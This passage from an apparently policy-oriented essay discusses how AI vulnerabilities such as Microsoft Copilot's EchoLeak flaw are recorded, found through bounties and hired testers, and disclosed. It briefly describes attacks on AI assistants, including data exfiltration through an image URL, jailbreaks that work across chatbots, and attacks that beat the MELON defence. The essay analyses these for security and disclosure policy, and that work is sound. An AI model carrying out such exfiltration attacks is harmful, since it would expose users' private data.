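A year later, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) described another flaw that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information from Copilot. It has the same title as the EchoLeak record and almost the same one-sentence description. Customers can tell from the two record numbers that there were two flaws. They would also want to know whether the second was a variant that the first repair should have prevented, but the descriptions don't show this.

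Vulnerability identification numbers suit programming mistakes better than weaknesses in models. Musser and colleagues note that some models change constantly as they learn from new data, so an attack that works one day may fail the next. Models may also share a weakness, and if one jailbreak works on five companies' chatbots, it isn't obvious whether it should have one number or five. It is also unclear when the companies could mark it as fixed, since retraining may block the known wording without removing the weakness.

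### Bounties and hired testers

Outsiders do find flaws that companies have missed, and companies do fix them. Microsoft describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to smuggle data out through an image URL. Microsoft blocked this method with ordinary program code, which was meant to stop it entirely, whereas a filter might have caught only most such attacks. It then looked for similar methods and blocked some of those too.

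EchoLeak shows the limits of this approach. It came to light after Rehberger's report and also extracted data from Copilot. Aim had spent three months studying Copilot, partly to develop its own protections. Only a large bounty would pay for that much work by a skilled team, and a company that relies on security startups will mostly hear about flaws that bring those startups publicity.

A researcher who attacks a live product without permission may be breaking anti-hacking law. Musser and colleagues point out that a company can reduce this risk by publishing a bounty programme that invites outsiders to test its systems. They also advise against changing that law for machine learning, because a new offence might cover too much and malicious attacks are probably already illegal under other laws.

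Hired testers can examine parts of a product that outsiders never see. Microsoft had Casaba Security test nine versions of Copilot, says that it resolved what Casaba found, and lets customers download a report. Microsoft doesn't give the date of the test in its security documentation. Casaba may have missed the EchoLeak vulnerability if it tested before January 2025, or checked the repair if it tested later. Customers can't treat the test as evidence about the current product without knowing the date and version tested.

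Microsoft also chose and paid the tester, as companies usually do. A tester who depends on the client for further work has a reason to test less rigorously. Musser and colleagues suggest that governments provide test beds or audit tools for a few high-risk uses. They cite as a model the US government's voluntary tests of facial recognition, which developers can use to look for bias in their products. Those tests are evidence that a government can run a common test for years, but auditing a defence requires new attacks each time, which a fixed test of bias does not.

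The best evidence for outside review in this field is METR's published review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The review found a weakness in the report's argument. METR could explain and criticise, but it could not force Anthropic to act, so it left the consequences to others.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

All these proposals involve telling someone about a weakness, and attackers may learn of it too. The usual compromise in software is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after the repair. This works less well for flaws that have no full repair. Musser and colleagues report that one participant in the 2022 workshop argued for keeping such flaws secret for longer, because publication would only help attackers. Another argued for telling users sooner, because they cannot protect themselves while they wait for a repair that may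 never come.

The case for secrecy is strongest when a flaw is hard to find and the maker is close to repairing it. Suppose, using invented rates, that a criminal has a 5% chance each month of independently discovering the flaw. Over five months the chance is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. If the monthly chance is 20%, the five-month chance rises to about 67%, and customers have probably spent part of that time exposed to an attack that the maker and the criminal know about but they don't. Aim's three months of work suggest that EchoLeak was fairly hard to find, but automated attackers may find such flaws much faster.

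Aim waited for the full repair, and Gruss hoped that other companies with similar products would then "wake up". During those five months, they could have had the same weakness without knowing it. Aim could have warned them privately, though telling more companies would have made a leak more likely.

Keeping a defence's design secret has some value, but attackers who didn't know how the MELON defence worked still beat it most of the time. A company that hid the design would also have made it harder for customers to discover this weakness.

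Compulsory disclosure could also discourage companies from looking for flaws. Musser and colleagues report that AI vulnerabilities attract so much attention that some organisations may prefer not to know about their own. A rule that punishes companies only for flaws they know about would give them another reason not to look. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring companies to test for flaws, as Article 55 does for the largest models, and by treating a company that finds and reports a flaw more leniently than one that never looked.

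Much of the conflict over disclosure disappears when each party receives the information it can use. The maker needs the full attack method to repair the flaw. A regulator or auditor may need it to judge the repair, and can receive it in confidence. Customers mostly need to know which data was exposed, for how long, and how the maker checked for victims. The workshop's participants broadly supported this limited openness, and many stressed that it should not mean publishing every vulnerability.

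Microsoft could have told its customers when EchoLeak first became possible, which logs it searched and what signs of an attack it looked for. After the repair, those details would have been of little use to an attacker, but they would have helped customers judge whether "no customers were affected" meant that there had been no attack or only that there was no way to detect one.
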